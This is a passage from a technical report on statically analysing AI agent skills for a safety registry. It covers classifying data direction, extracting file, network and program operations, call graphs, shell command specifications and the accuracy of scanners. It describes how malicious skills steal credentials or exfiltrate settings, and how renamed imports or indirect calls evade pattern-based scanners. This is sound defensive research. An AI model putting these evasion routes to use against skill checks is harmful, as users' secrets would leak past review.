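This report defines direction relative to the running script. The script is the inside, and everything else is outside, including files on the same disk and programs that the script starts.

- `in`: the script receives data from the target, and its code keeps or uses the data.
- `out`: the script passes data to the target.
- `both`: the script does both.
- `none`: the script does neither.
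- `unresolved`: the analyser cannot tell.

Constants, the fixed values that the author wrote into the code, do not count as data when the script sends them to a host or passes them to a program, because they reveal nothing about the user's files or secrets. Without this rule, `out` would cover nearly everything, since even a simple download sends an address to the server. Constants do count when the script writes them to a file, because a fixed line of text in the right file can change how the machine behaves.

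The next table applies the definition to five cases that simpler rules get wrong.

| Case | Direction | A simpler rule and its result |
|---|---|---|
| A GET request with private text in its address | `out` | Go by the HTTP verb: a read |
| A POST request that sends a fixed query and uses the answer | `in` | Go by the HTTP verb: a write |
| A script that waits for connections and serves files to callers | `both` | Go by who connects: inbound |
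| Saving a report in a folder that another program synchronises online | `out`, to a file | Go by network calls: nothing leaves |
| Starting a program with a secret among its arguments | `out`, to a program | Go by the type: a program runs |

The first two cases concern request types in HTTP, the web's protocol. A GET request normally fetches data and a POST request normally submits it, and SkillFortify uses this convention to choose between network READ and WRITE. But a GET request can also send data to the server, as text added to the end of the address. A skill that declared network READ could send the user's settings this way without exceeding its declared level. SkillFortify's separate search for dangerous patterns might still catch the script, but the capability check would not.

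The opposite error is also possible. Many services accept searches by POST because a long query fits better in the body of a request than in its address. GraphQL, a widely used query language for web services, usually uses POST even for plain reads. SkillFortify would label these requests WRITE, although they may only fetch public data. Bhardwaj's levels describe whether a request may change the resource at the other end, and the verb is reasonable evidence of that, but it is poor evidence of whether the request sends out the user's data.

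Metere treats `requests.get` as network egress, meaning outgoing traffic. This catches a GET request that carries private text, but it assigns the same capability to a script that downloads a list of packages as to one that uploads a key. Liao and colleagues need to distinguish these scripts because their policy grants permission to retrieve data from a host separately from permission to release data to it. To apply that policy, the analyser has to examine what the script puts into the request and what it does with the response, as well as the verb and the fact that it connects.

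The script that waits for connections sends files out over a connection that someone else opens. It is simplest to record who opens the connection in the operation type, with "network listen" separate from "network send", and to use the direction field only for the data. BIV's list also has a separate type for inbound connections.

When the script writes a file to a synchronised folder, a different program uploads it later. The record should include only the write to the file, because that is all the script does, and whether the folder is synchronised depends on the user's machine. A checker running on that machine can keep a list of synchronised folders and add a note to the target, but a checker at a registry has no way to identify them.

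A secret passed as a command argument leaves the script, even if it stays on the machine. The program that receives it may send it on, and on many systems other users can read it in the list of running programs. Programs also normally inherit the environment variables of whatever started them. Counting this inheritance would mark nearly every operation that runs a program as `out`, so inherited variables affect the direction field only when the script sets them specially for the new program.

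The definition misses leaks that occur when a script uses private information to choose between two fixed requests. The receiver can infer something about that information from which request arrives, even though both requests contain only constants. The condition field at least records that the script made a choice and what the choice depended on.

### What security logs mean by direction

The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF), a shared format for security logs, has a field called `direction_id` that records who opened a connection, not which way the data moved. According to Tenzir's *network connection info*, which reproduces this part of the schema, "outbound" means that the connection originated inside the network and went to a service outside it. "Inbound" means the reverse, and "lateral" means a connection between two machines inside the network. An agent safety check that copied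 this field would therefore label both downloading a manual and uploading a private key as outbound.

This is less of a problem for logs, because they can also contain measurements. OCSF has separate fields for bytes received and bytes sent, as Splunk's *4001* shows in its mapping of the schema to Splunk's own fields. An analyst who sees a large count of sent bytes can suspect an upload. Static analysis has no counts because nothing has run, so a static record that copied only `direction_id` would lose the more useful part of what a log records.

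Other schemas use the word "direction" differently. In the Elastic Common Schema, Elastic recommends two sets of values for the same field, "ingress" and "egress" for events seen from a single machine, and terms such as "inbound" and "outbound" for events seen from the edge of a network. OpenTelemetry, a standard for monitoring data, has a field for the direction of traffic at a machine's network interface, with values such as "transmit", and warns against using it for the logical direction of a connection. Symantec's *network connection* has one field for who initiated a connection and another for the direction of traffic. However, Symantec describes the values of both fields in the same words, as whether a connection was "accepted" or "initiated". Combining records from all these sources under one heading would mix at least two different facts.

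OCSF's value for "unknown" is worth borrowing, and so is its use of separate fields for a connection's direction and the boundary it crosses. In lmodel's copy of the schema, the boundary of a traditional network can be local, internal or external. An operation's target is usually enough to determine the boundary, since a path is on the machine unless the folder is shared, and `localhost` is the machine itself. With a separate boundary field, `out` can also describe both a file write and an upload without suggesting that they carry the same risk.

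### What a missing destination costs

BIV records each data flow as the type of the source, any transformations on the way, and the type of the sink. For notes-backup, that would be an environment read followed by outbound HTTP. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the flow does not include the destination, so a call to a skill's own service looks like a call to any other host.

This can affect the labels that BIV assigns later. One of the 15 rules in its intent classifier labels a mismatch as credential theft when sensitive environment access occurs with outbound network traffic. If BIV counted `NOTES_TOKEN` as sensitive, notes-backup would fit the rule, because its author forgot to declare the environment read. Credential theft is the largest adversarial class in Wu and colleagues' results, at 8.2 per cent of all classified mismatches. The flows alone do not show how many of these mismatches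 come from skills logging in to the service that issued the token. The human check of BIV did not cover the intent labels.

Recording the destination would let a reviewer compare the host with the service named in the skill's description, although it would not settle each case. It would also show when many unrelated skills send data to the same unfamiliar address, which counts of operation types cannot show.

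### The records for notes-backup

These are the complete records for the four operations in notes-backup, as a registry could write them without access to any user's machine.

| Field | Line 4 | Line 5 | Line 6 | Line 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type | environment read | file read | network send | program run |
| Target | `NOTES_TOKEN` | `<home>/.config/notes/settings.json`; symbolic links unresolved | `https`, `api.notes.example`, port 443, `/v1/backup`; redirects unresolved | `git`, argument `pull`, in `<cwd>`; program file unresolved |
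| Direction | `in` | `in` | `out` | `none` |
| Sensitivity | yes | unresolved | does not apply | does not apply |
| Location | `scripts/backup.py`, line 4: `os.environ["NOTES_TOKEN"]` | `scripts/backup.py`, line 5: `settings.read_text()` | `scripts/backup.py`, line 6: `requests.post(...)` | `scripts/backup.py`, line 7: `subprocess.run(["git", "pull"])` |
| Provenance | syntax tree | syntax tree | syntax tree | syntax tree |
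| Certainty | definite | definite | definite | definite |
| Condition | no test | no test | no test | no test |

The settings file's sensitivity is unresolved because the script does not show the file's contents, which could include a password. Line 6 is marked `out` rather than `both` because the script ignores the server's answer. "No test" means no `if` or similar statement controls the line. An error on an earlier line would still stop the script, but noting this in every record would make the field useless.

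Line 7 has the direction `none` because the script passes git only constants and does not use its output. This direction covers only the exchange between the script and git. Git's own operations need separate records, which stay unresolved until the checker has a description of what `git pull` does. Git also inherits `NOTES_TOKEN` from the script, although it doesn't need the token. The target also shows something easy to miss in the code, which is that `git pull` will update whichever repository the agent is working in, because the script never names the notes folder that the author meant to update.

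## Extracting operations from Python and JavaScript

A person can read the seven lines of notes-backup and write its records by hand, but a registry needs a program that does this for every new skill. For Python and JavaScript, the program can work in seven steps:

1. Find every file that can run.
2. Parse each file into a syntax tree.
3. Work out what each imported name refers to.
4. Compare each call with a table of functions that perform operations.
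5. Recover the arguments, such as the path or the host.
6. Carry known values through assignments and function calls.
7. Write a record for each match, with its file and line.

In practice steps 5 and 6 run together, because many arguments are variables whose values come from earlier lines.

A script's name doesn't always end in `.py` or `.js`. In *When Static Reachability Says No*, Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski (2026) ran the code-analysis tool Joern on five Python projects. The script that starts one of them, autojump, has no `.py` ending and was missing from the results. The first line of such a file often names the program that should run it, so the analyser should check that line as well as the file name. Settings files can also contain commands. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a malicious skill's `config.yaml` holds the command that copies the user's cloud credentials,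 and a JavaScript file uploads them. An analyser that opened only the JavaScript would miss the copying.

Parsing can fail, for example when a Python 3 parser is given Python 2 code. The analyser should then write a single record for the whole file, with the type `unresolved`.

When a script imports a module, Python normally searches the script's own folder before the installed libraries. If a skill includes a file called `requests.py`, line 1 of notes-backup loads that file instead of the well-known library. The analyser therefore has to check the skill's files before it uses the function table.

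### Running the steps on notes-backup

The next table shows what each name refers to after each line, and which record the line produces.

| Line | Names afterwards | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `os`, `subprocess` and `requests` are the libraries of those names | none |
| 2 | `Path` is `pathlib.Path` | none |
| 3 | `settings` is the path `<home>/.config/notes/settings.json` | none |
| 4 | `token` is text of unknown value from `NOTES_TOKEN` | environment read |
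| 5 | `text` is the unknown content of the settings file | file read |
| 6 | no change | network send |
| 7 | no change | program run |

On line 3 the analyser has to assemble the path. The syntax tree contains three division signs, one nested inside another, and the analyser works outwards from the innermost:

- `Path.home()` gives `<home>`
- `/ ".config"` gives `<home>/.config`
- `/ "notes"` gives `<home>/.config/notes`
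- `/ "settings.json"` gives `<home>/.config/notes/settings.json`

The slash here joins folder names instead of dividing numbers because the value on its left is a `Path` object. The analyser needs one rule for slashes that follow paths and another for calls to `os.path.join`.

Line 4 reads the variable with square brackets instead of a call. Square brackets have their own kind of node in the tree, so the function table must list some reads as well as calls. On line 5, `settings.read_text()` doesn't show what kind of object `settings` is, and the analyser can match the call to `pathlib.Path.read_text` only because it has recorded that line 3 produced a path. On line 6, the address is a constant, but `data=text` passes content from outside the script, so the record's direction is `out`. Line 7 passes a list of two constants.

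Carrying values through function calls works in a similar way. Suppose the author had put the upload in a function:

```python
def send(path, body):
    requests.post("https://api.notes.example" + path, data=body)

send("/v1/backup", text)
```

Inside the function, `path` could be anything. The last line supplies the value, so the analyser copies `"/v1/backup"` into `path` and recovers the full address. If another line called `send("/v1/log", "done")`, the analyser could analyse the function once for all callers or separately for each call. Analysing it once takes less computing time but mixes up the two addresses with the two bodies, so the record could no longer show which address receives the settings. Analysing each call separately keeps each address with its own body.

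JavaScript needs a few changes. It has two import systems, `require` and `import`, and both let the author rename what they load. `fetch` needs no import, so the table must list it as a built-in name, and the analyser must check that the script has not defined its own `fetch`. The data that `fetch` sends is usually inside an object passed as the second argument, as in `{ method: "POST", body: text }`, so the analyser must look inside that object to find it.

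### What the function table contains

An entry in the table needs more than a function's name and operation type. It also has to state which argument holds the target, which arguments carry data out, and what the function returns. Four entries might look like this:

| Function | Type | Target | Data going out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `pathlib.Path.read_text` | file read | the object before the dot | none | the file's text |
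| `requests.post` | network send | `url` | `data`, `json`, `files`, `params`, `headers` | the server's answer |
| `subprocess.run` | program run | `args` | `args`, `input`, `env` | the program's output, if captured |
| `fetch` (JavaScript) | network send | first argument | `body` and `headers` in the second argument | the server's answer |

Wang and colleagues give each of their categories similar slots, such as a path and content for file operations. MalSkills uses 2,665 matching rules for ten programming languages.

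Whoever writes the table has to decide which operations to leave out. For example, `Path.home()` reads the `HOME` environment variable on most systems, so line 3 of notes-backup technically performs an environment read too. Including that read in the table would add a record for thousands of scripts without helping reviewers.

It is also hard to know when the table is complete. Rahman and colleagues took only 127 of the 227 Java calls on their list from the language's documentation. They took another 66 from vulnerability fixes and 26 from examples of weaknesses. They also added the constructor, the call that creates an object, for most classes with a sensitive method. If a later version of the language gives such a class a new sensitive method, the list will at least include the call that creates the object. This also produces records for some objects that the script creates but never uses.

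Tables become outdated as programmers write new functions that call the old ones. *Wrappers* inside the skill, like `send` above, cause little trouble, because the analyser still finds `requests.post` in the wrapper's body. Third-party libraries are harder to analyse. For example, the Python library fabric runs commands on other machines through `Connection(...).run(...)`, and its source code is usually not in the skill's folder. Unless the table has an entry for this call, the analyser records nothing.

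In MalSkills, a language model also reads the files and is instructed to treat such wrappers like the functions they wrap. The system turns the model's repeated findings into rules, each of which records the operation type, the words that trigger a match and the structure of the arguments. It tests each rule on held-out skills before adding it to the table.

Wang and colleagues measured each part's contribution by removing it. The full system caught 92 of 100 malicious skills. Without the rules it caught 27, and without the language model's extraction it caught 91. Known functions were therefore enough for almost every skill in this test, but the test probably overstates how well the table of known functions works. The malicious skills came from public incident reports, which over-represent attacks that a scanner or reviewer already recognised. The score also counts skills, so a system that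 missed several operations in a skill could still get credit for catching it.

Method calls on objects of unknown type, such as `client.post(note)` in the earlier example, are also hard to classify. *PyFlow* (2026), a paper on a framework for analysing Python, notes that the language has no type system that would identify most call targets before the program runs. Programmers can add type labels, but Python does not enforce them, and an untrusted author could write false ones. Matching every method called `post` would catch the web client but also many harmless objects. Tracing `client` back to the line that created it is more exact, but fails when the object comes from somewhere the analyser cannot follow. Recording the call as a "possible" network send, as suggested earlier, at least keeps it visible.

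### Finding a renamed call

The simplest extractors search the text for patterns such as `requests.post(`. Renaming an import is ordinary Python, and it is enough to defeat that search:

```python
from requests import post as save

save("https://api.notes.example/v1/backup", data=text)
```

The pattern doesn't appear in this code. A broader search for `post` would find the import line, but it would also match comments, variable names and any text about blog posts. An analyser that works on the syntax tree uses the import to resolve `save` to `requests.post`, then matches the call on the last line.

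Now suppose the author passes the function to another function:

```python
def deliver(action, body):
    action("https://api.notes.example/v1/backup", data=body)

deliver(save, text)
```

The tree shows a call to `action`, which is only a parameter name. To find out which function it refers to, the analyser needs a *call graph*, a map of which functions each part of the program can call. The graph has to record that `deliver` receives `save` as its first argument, so that the call to `action` leads to `requests.post`.

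| Form of the call | Text pattern | Syntax tree and imports | Call graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| `requests.post(url, data=text)` | found | found | found |
| `save(url, data=text)` | missed | found | found |
| `deliver(save, text)` | missed | missed | found, if the tool follows functions passed as values |

Building such a graph is circular, as *Call Me Maybe* (Bhuiyan, Pellegrino and colleagues, 2025) explains for JavaScript. To determine what `action` refers to, the analyser needs the calls to `deliver`, which are part of the graph it is still building. Tools can start with the obvious calls, use them to find which functions each variable may hold, add the resulting calls, and repeat until nothing changes.

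A simpler precaution, which needs no graph, is for the extractor to record a possible network send on any line where `save` appears without being called. The record would lack the target, but the operation would no longer be missing.

### How many calls the graphs miss

Measured recall depends heavily on what researchers compare the call graph with. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski review earlier tests of PyCG, a call-graph builder for Python. It found about 70 per cent of the calls in call graphs built by hand. It found only 49 per cent of the calls observed while 39 projects ran, mostly because it does not model calls on Python's built-in types. Some of the missed calls are therefore actions such as adding an item to a list, which a safety check can ignore.

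*CPyGraph* (2026) reports 100 per cent recall and 98.9 per cent precision for a newer Python tool's call graphs on a fixed set of test questions. Such a set helps find mistakes in the tool, but it can only contain constructs its designers thought of, so the result does not conflict with the 49 per cent measured on running projects.

For JavaScript, Bhuiyan and colleagues cite a recall of 62 per cent for WALA, an established analysis toolkit. In their own tests on popular libraries, the code scanner CodeQL left 60 per cent of call sites unresolved. They trained a neural network to rank the functions that each of these sites might call. It ranked the right function first in 42 per cent of cases and among the first five in 72 per cent. Because its first choice is wrong more than half the time, it could support a "possible" record but not a "definite" one. It could also help a reviewer decide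 where to look.

Missing calls matter most when a tool uses the graph to dismiss code as unreachable. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski tested this with two command-line programs. For each program, they listed the functions that Joern's graph showed as unreachable from its starting points, then ran the program to see which functions executed.

| Program | Functions | "Unreachable" according to the graph | Of these, executed |
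|---|---|---|---|
| asciinema | 134 | 123 | 113 |
| Sublist3r | 98 | 24 | 19 |

These are minimum error counts, since a function that did not run in the tests may still run at other times. They do not give a typical error rate for Python, because the researchers chose two small programs on which Joern already disagreed with a hand-built graph.

Many of the missing calls resemble `deliver`. Asciinema, which records terminal sessions, stores a class for each subcommand and later uses whichever one the user asked for. Other calls were missing because some code, such as a `with` block, runs a function without an explicit call. Restoring only four missing calls would have made 50 of the 113 functions reachable. One of the four leads to `pty.record`, which a security rule had flagged for the way it runs operating-system commands. The graph marked that function as unreachable, although asciinema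 runs it to make a recording.

An extractor for untrusted code should record every operation it finds in a file, even in functions that nothing appears to call. An agent can load one function from a script without running the rest, so the script's usual starting point doesn't reliably show what will run. Recording everything adds records for unused code, especially when a skill includes a copy of a large library. The extractor could note in the condition field that it found no call to the function, so that reviewers can leave these records until last.

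Call-graph builders usually give no sign of where they gave up. Rafieian, Hicks and Wei (2026), in *Agentic Root Cause Reasoning and Localization of Unsoundness in Static Call Graph*, added warnings to three such tools for Java. They compared each tool's graph with calls recorded while programs ran, and a language-model agent proposed a cause for each missing call. Their system accepted the proposal only if three checks agreed:

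- code added to the running program detected the suspected pattern;
- a small test program reproduced the missing call;
- a warning inserted in the tool appeared when the tool processed the pattern.

The warnings flagged between 74 and 92 per cent of the gaps in programs not used in this training. The result covers only Java, but the idea suits operation records well. An extractor for Python or JavaScript could write an `unresolved` record wherever it cannot resolve an operation, and the list would then show most of the gaps.

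### When a variable can have several values

Each variable in notes-backup holds one value, so the analyser can substitute that value wherever the variable is used. Code with branches and loops needs *abstract interpretation*, which runs the program on summaries of values instead of the values themselves. Metere summarises paths as sets of regular text patterns, network targets as host patterns and numbers as ranges.

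The result for a script is a set of pairs, each with a capability and a summarised value. Metere arranges these sets in a *lattice*, an ordering in which any two elements have a smallest element that covers both. One set is below another if the second contains everything in the first. The lattice runs from bottom (no effect) to top (any effect), both introduced earlier.

Each kind of statement has a *transfer rule* that computes the summaries after the statement from the summaries before it. For example, `requests.get(u)` adds the pair (`net.egress`, summary of `u`). `open(p, 'w')` adds (`fs.write.irrev`, summary of `p`), because the `'w'` mode irreversibly erases the file's old contents.

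Suppose notes-backup chose its host by region:

```python
if region == "eu":
    host = "eu.notes.example"
else:
    host = "api.notes.example"
requests.post(f"https://{host}/v1/backup", data=text)
```

The analyser does not know the region, so it follows both branches:

1. After the `if` branch, `host` is {`eu.notes.example`}.
2. After the `else` branch, `host` is {`api.notes.example`}.
3. Where the branches meet, the analyser *joins* the summaries, and `host` becomes {`eu.notes.example`, `api.notes.example`}.
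4. The call then produces two pairs, (`net.egress`, `eu.notes.example`) and (`net.egress`, `api.notes.example`).

The extractor should record these pairs as one definite network send with two possible hosts. Two separate records marked "possible" wouldn't show that the script sends the text in either case.

If the analyser could keep only one pattern for `host`, the join would give `*.notes.example`, which also covers hosts that the script never contacts. If the two hosts were unrelated, the only common pattern might be `*`, which matches any host. Both patterns are sound over-approximations, but a reviewer can do little with `*`. Keeping a small set of exact values avoids this loss of precision until the set becomes too large.

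Joins also lose the connection between variables. If one branch paired a public message with the European host and the other paired the settings text with the main host, the joined state would allow all four combinations of text and host. The record would then show that the settings might go to the European host, although no run of the program sends them there.

The analyser re-analyses a loop's body until the summaries stop changing, which may never happen. If a loop adds `/old` to the folder name `notes` each time, the possible values are `notes`, `notes/old`, `notes/old/old` and so on. *Widening* replaces this growing set with a broader pattern such as `notes*`. Adding `/old` to any name that fits the pattern gives another name that fits it, so the analyser can stop.

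Metere illustrates the method with a skill that fetches a web page, saves it in a cache folder and reads it back to summarise it. The analysis finds network access to `*.example.com`, reads from the cache and writes to the cache. The skill's author had declared the first two but not the writes, so the operations found are not a subset of those declared. The operator can then ask for a fuller declaration or a different script.

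Metere proves that the method misses no effect if every rule is sound, but the proof does not cover Metere's own pattern-based tool. The guarantee depends heavily on the function table. If the analyser assumes that an unlisted library function does nothing, one missing entry breaks the guarantee. If it assumes that the function could do anything, a single call to an unlisted function raises the whole result to the top of the lattice. Scanners usually make the first assumption because the second would flag a large share of harmless scripts.

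### How well BIV's extraction works

BIV walks the syntax tree of Python code and follows data between functions, but for JavaScript and TypeScript it matches text patterns within a single file. A pattern for `readFile(` would miss the function if the code renamed it, and a pattern loose enough to catch the new name would also match a lot of harmless code. MalSkills parses both languages and traces arguments in both, so BIV's weaker analysis of JavaScript is a design choice. It makes BIV's results less complete for a language that many skills use.

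The panel of language models mentioned earlier reviewed 167 claimed capabilities in its 69 skills. One panel member, Claude Opus 4.6, had also done the language-model part of the extraction. The results from the other two are therefore the more independent:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Claims that Gemini 3.1 Pro upheld | 73.7% |
| Claims that GPT-OSS 120B upheld | 48.5% |
| Pooled precision, the average of the two | 61.1% |
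| Claims that at least one upheld | 76.6% |
| Decisions on which they agreed | 68.9% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.386 |

*Cohen's kappa* measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for full agreement. Two judges who upheld claims at these rates but decided independently would agree about 49.3 per cent of the time. These judges agreed 68.9 per cent of the time, so kappa is (0.689 − 0.493) / (1 − 0.493), which matches the published 0.386 apart from rounding and indicates weak agreement. The figures also imply that both judges upheld only about 46 per cent of the claims, so the measured precision could be anywhere from 46 to 77 per cent, depending on whether both judges or only one must uphold a claim.

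The sample also limits the result. BIV had classed 48 of its skills as malicious and 21 as safe, whereas it classes fewer than one in ten as malicious across the whole registry. Precision on ordinary skills could therefore be higher or lower than 61.1 per cent. The 74.8 per cent for claims from code, mentioned earlier, probably includes the votes of Claude Opus 4.6, because both that figure and the 64.6 per cent for claims from instructions are above the overall 61.1 per cent. An average cannot be lower than both of the groups that make it up.

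The panel put recall at roughly 65 to 70 per cent, so BIV missed about a third of the capabilities that the judges considered present. This estimate includes Claude Opus 4.6 as a judge. It also counts a capability as found when BIV detected the behaviour but gave it a broader or narrower type than the judges did. The calculation leaves out capabilities that BIV and all the judges overlooked, so true recall may well be lower. Recall is measured per capability in each skill, so finding one of five network calls can count as a full success.

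The human study of 150 mismatches, described earlier, produced better figures for precision. One of the two people was an author of the paper, and neither saw the classifier's output. Both reached a definite answer in 122 cases. They agreed that the evidence supported the claim in 107 of these and that it did not in three. The other twelve are the disputes over which capability applied. Precision on the 122 cases is therefore between 87.7 per cent, if all twelve count as errors, and 97.5 per cent, if none does. In the remaining 28 cases, at least one person could not decide. Both people upheld the claim in 107 of all 150 cases, or 71 per cent.

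This study cannot reveal missed operations. The two people also did not check whether BIV had recovered the right path or host, and some of the 150 cases were based on written instructions instead of code. Neither the panel nor the human study reports results for Python and JavaScript separately, so the accuracy lost by using text patterns for JavaScript is still unmeasured. Researchers could measure it by running a sample of skills in an isolated environment, logging every file, connection and program that each script touches, and comparing the log with BIV's records for each language.

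## Reading shell commands and written instructions

Line 7 of notes-backup runs `git pull`, but an extractor for Python can record only that a program runs. To find out what git does to the disk and the network, the checker has to interpret the command. The same problem comes up with shell scripts, the example commands in a skill's SKILL.md file, and the commands an agent writes while it works. The agent also acts on the rest of SKILL.md, which is ordinary prose, and no parser exists for that.

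### Why a shell line needs a different method

In a Python call, the function's name and its arguments are separate nodes in the syntax tree. A shell command is mostly text, and the shell rewrites that text before it starts any program. The following line does roughly what lines 5 and 6 of notes-backup do, without the token:

```sh
cat "$HOME/.config/notes/settings.json" | curl --data-binary @- https://api.notes.example/v1/backup > reply.txt
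```

The shell performs *expansion*, replacing `$HOME` with the path of the user's home directory. `cat` prints the settings file, and the *pipe* (`|`) passes that text to `curl`, a program that transfers data over the network. The argument `@-` makes `curl` send the piped text. This meaning is specific to `curl`, and the shell treats `@-` as ordinary characters. The *redirection* (`>`) makes the shell itself create `reply.txt` and write the server's answer to it. An extractor that examined only the arguments of `cat` and `curl` would miss this file write.

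Expansion can change more than a path. *Command substitution*, written `$(...)`, runs one command and inserts its output into another. If the variable `file` holds the name `my notes.txt`, `rm $file` without quotation marks around the variable tries to delete two files, `my` and `notes.txt`. The program's name can also come from a variable, and then the analyser may be unable to determine which program runs.

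Greenberg, Kallas and Vasilakis (2021), in *Unix Shell Programming*, list this dynamism among the shell's essential shortcomings and complain that academia and industry have largely ignored the shell. *ShellFuzzer* (2024) still reported little research on the rigorous analysis of shell scripts. Kallas, Mustafa and colleagues faced the same problem when trying to make scripts run faster in *Practically Correct, Just-in-Time Shell Script Parallelization*. They analyze scripts as they run, because expansion often depends on the current state of the shell and the file system. An agent's permission gate has a similar advantage over a registry, because it sees the command on the user's machine, where `$HOME` has a value.

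### From a command line to records

Extraction takes five steps:

1. Parse the text with a shell parser.
2. Split compound commands into simple ones.
3. Unwrap launchers, which are programs that start other programs.
4. Look up each program's specification.
5. Write a record for each operation.

Before parsing, the analyser has to find the shell code, which is hard when the code is inside a document. Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, ran a command classifier over the code blocks of 66,192 skills from ClawHub. Skill authors often label a code block with its language, and an early version of the extractor mistook labels such as `python` and `node` for shell commands, because programs with those names exist. Fixing this removed 110,319 blocks from those counted as shell code. The public dataset had also lost its line breaks, which made it impossible to tell where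 one command in a block ended and the next began. A registry has the original files and should parse those.

Matching text patterns also misclassifies some shell commands. Taneja and Weber checked 100 flagged skills by hand and found that 92 were flagged correctly. In five of the eight errors, the script piped a download into a program that only formats the result, and the classifier labeled this as running downloaded code. In another check, the classifier reported a destructive command where the script only wrote a file containing the text of one. A shell parser would have marked that text as data.

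Splitting `cd notes && git pull || echo failed` gives three simple commands. The `&&` means that git runs only if `cd` succeeds, and the `||` means that `echo` runs only if something before it fails. Both conditions belong in the condition field. The analyser also has to track the effect of `cd`. If the script starts in `<cwd>`, git runs in `<cwd>/notes`, and the record should show that folder.

*Unwrapping* means looking past launchers such as `sudo`, which runs a command as another user, and `env`, which can set environment variables for a command, to find the program they run. In `sudo -u backup env TZ=UTC git pull`, that program is git. The analyser must handle each launcher's syntax, or it will mistake the username `backup` for the program. `xargs` runs a program on names it receives through a pipe. In `find . -name "*.tmp" | xargs rm`, the files to delete come from the output of `find`,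 so the analyser can recover the pattern `*.tmp` only if it can also interpret `find` commands. Otherwise it should record a deletion with an unresolved target. Another common launcher, `bash -c`, takes a whole command line as an argument, and the analyser has to parse that argument as a new command line.

Taneja and Weber also tested their classifier on commands rewritten without changing their effects. It recognised all 20 commands wrapped in another command and all 15 placed in a chain of commands, but only one of five with altered quotation marks. A parser that removes quotation marks as the shell does should handle the last group easily.

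The *specification* serves the same purpose as the function table for Python. It must state which flags take a value, which arguments are paths or hosts, and what the program does with them. For example, curl lets users combine flags, so `-sLo manual.txt` contains `-s`, `-L` and `-o`, and only `-o` takes the file name. Without a specification, a program's further operations stay unresolved. BIV skips most of this work. Wu and colleagues search shell scripts for fixed pieces of text, one file at a time.

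### What `git pull` and `curl` do

A specification for git adds several records to the single one for line 7. The new records' directions are relative to git, which is now the running program.

| Type | Target | Direction | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| file read | git's settings in `<home>` and in the repository | `in` | definite |
| network send | the address in the repository's settings; unresolved | `both` | possible |
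| file write | the repository's `.git` folder, which holds its history | `out` | definite |
| file write | the user's notes in the repository | `out` | possible |
| program run | a script set to run after each update; unresolved | `unresolved` | possible |

The type "network send" shows only which side opens the connection. The direction is `both` because git tells the server which versions it already has and then receives the missing ones. Git might not open a connection, because the stored address can be a folder on the same disk. A checker on the user's machine can read that address and fill in the target.

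For curl, the flags decide which operations occur:

| Command | Operations |
|---|---|
| `curl https://notes.example/manual.txt` | network send, direction `in` |
| `curl -o manual.txt https://notes.example/manual.txt` | network send, direction `in`; file write to `<cwd>/manual.txt` |
| `curl -T settings.json https://api.notes.example/v1/backup` | file read of `<cwd>/settings.json`; network send, direction `out` |

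The first command prints the manual to the screen, the second saves it and the third uploads a file. A rule that matched only the word `curl` would treat all three alike. Small differences in the arguments also matter. For example, `-d @settings.json` sends the file's contents, while `-d settings.json` sends only its name. Printing to the screen also affects agents differently from people, because an agent reads the output as part of its input and may follow instructions in it. The record should therefore note where the output goes.

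### Deriving specifications automatically

Writing specifications by hand is slow, and the same program can behave differently on Linux and macOS. Lamprou, Lazarek and colleagues (2025), in *Caruca*, automate the work with a system of the same name:

1. A language model reads the program's manual and lists its flags, options and arguments, with a type for each, such as a path or a whole number.
2. A generator builds valid command lines from the list and pairs them with different file arrangements. A path might lead to a file, a folder or nothing.
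3. The system runs each combination in a sandbox and records the program's requests to the operating system and its changes to files.
4. Fixed rules turn these recordings into a specification.

The language model takes part only in the first step, so a mistake about what the program does would have to come from the tests or the rules. There are many tests because a command's effect depends on its flags and on what is at the given path. For example, the deletion command `rm` deletes a file but refuses to delete a folder. With `-r`, it deletes the folder and everything inside. With `-f`, it ignores a missing path, and using both flags combines these effects. Caruca generates 8,749,056 combinations of command lines and file arrangements for `rm` alone.

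Lamprou and colleagues compared Caruca's specifications with those that earlier researchers had written by hand for 60 commands. Caruca produced correct specifications for 59 of them and found some constraints that the handwritten versions had missed. On a set of 120 commands, the language model described 99.7 per cent of the flags, options and arguments correctly. Caruca produced partial specifications for 103 of the 120 within an hour.

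By default, Caruca tests at most four flags and options together. That covers 99.998 per cent of the commands in a large collection of scripts from GitHub, but an untrusted author could use more. Caruca also doesn't vary environment variables, one of which can make curl send its requests through another server. Its specifications describe effects on files, the program's input and output, and whether copies can run in parallel. A safety check would also need the hosts that a program contacts and the data it sends. Caruca's recordings of operating-system requests would be a good start, but somebody would have to provide test servers for the programs to contact.

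### Following values through a whole script

Specifications cover single commands, but some effects depend on how commands combine. In 2015, an updater for Steam, a program for buying and running games, deleted users' files because of such a combination. The script stored the path of its own folder in a variable and later deleted everything under that path. When it failed to find the folder, the variable was empty, so the script started from the top of the disk and deleted everything the user had permission to change.

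*From Ahead-of- to Just-in-Time and Back Again* (Lazarek, Jung and colleagues, 2025) compares two repairs to this script that differ by one character. The first allows the deletion only if the folder is not the top of the disk, and the second only if it is. ShellCheck, the most widely used tool for finding mistakes in shell scripts, matches patterns in the code and does not detect that the first repair is safe and the second dangerous.

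*Ahead-of-time Analysis of Shell Program Effects* (Lazarek, Lamprou and colleagues) addresses this with SaSh, which uses *symbolic execution*. SaSh steps through a script with symbols in place of unknown values and records the conditions that make each path through the script possible. In the Steam script, it follows one path where the change of folder succeeds and another where it fails and the variable is empty. According to its specification, `rm` deletes every file path it receives. A solver, a program that checks whether a set of conditions can all hold, then confirms that the second path through the script can occur. SaSh found the mistake in the full 450-line script in 4.8 seconds.

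In a test on 116 documented bugs from 61 programs, SaSh found 115 and ShellCheck found 42. SaSh raised no false alarms on the corrected programs. But its designers derived the eight classes of bug it looks for from a review of these same programs, so the test probably overstates how well it performs. They also reported 70 previously unknown bugs to 44 open-source projects, which is better evidence that the method works on new scripts.

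None of this measures how well SaSh would handle malicious code. SaSh assumes that commands succeed unless the script's own logic depends on their failing, and it reports only behaviour that looks like a mistake. A script that uploads a private key may work as its author intended and contain none of the eight kinds of bug. For a safety check, the useful part of SaSh is its tracking of variables, the current folder and the state of files from line to line. An extractor could use this tracking to fill in targets and write a record at each command, but it would have to drop the optimistic assumptions and follow many more execution paths.

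### Extracting operations from prose

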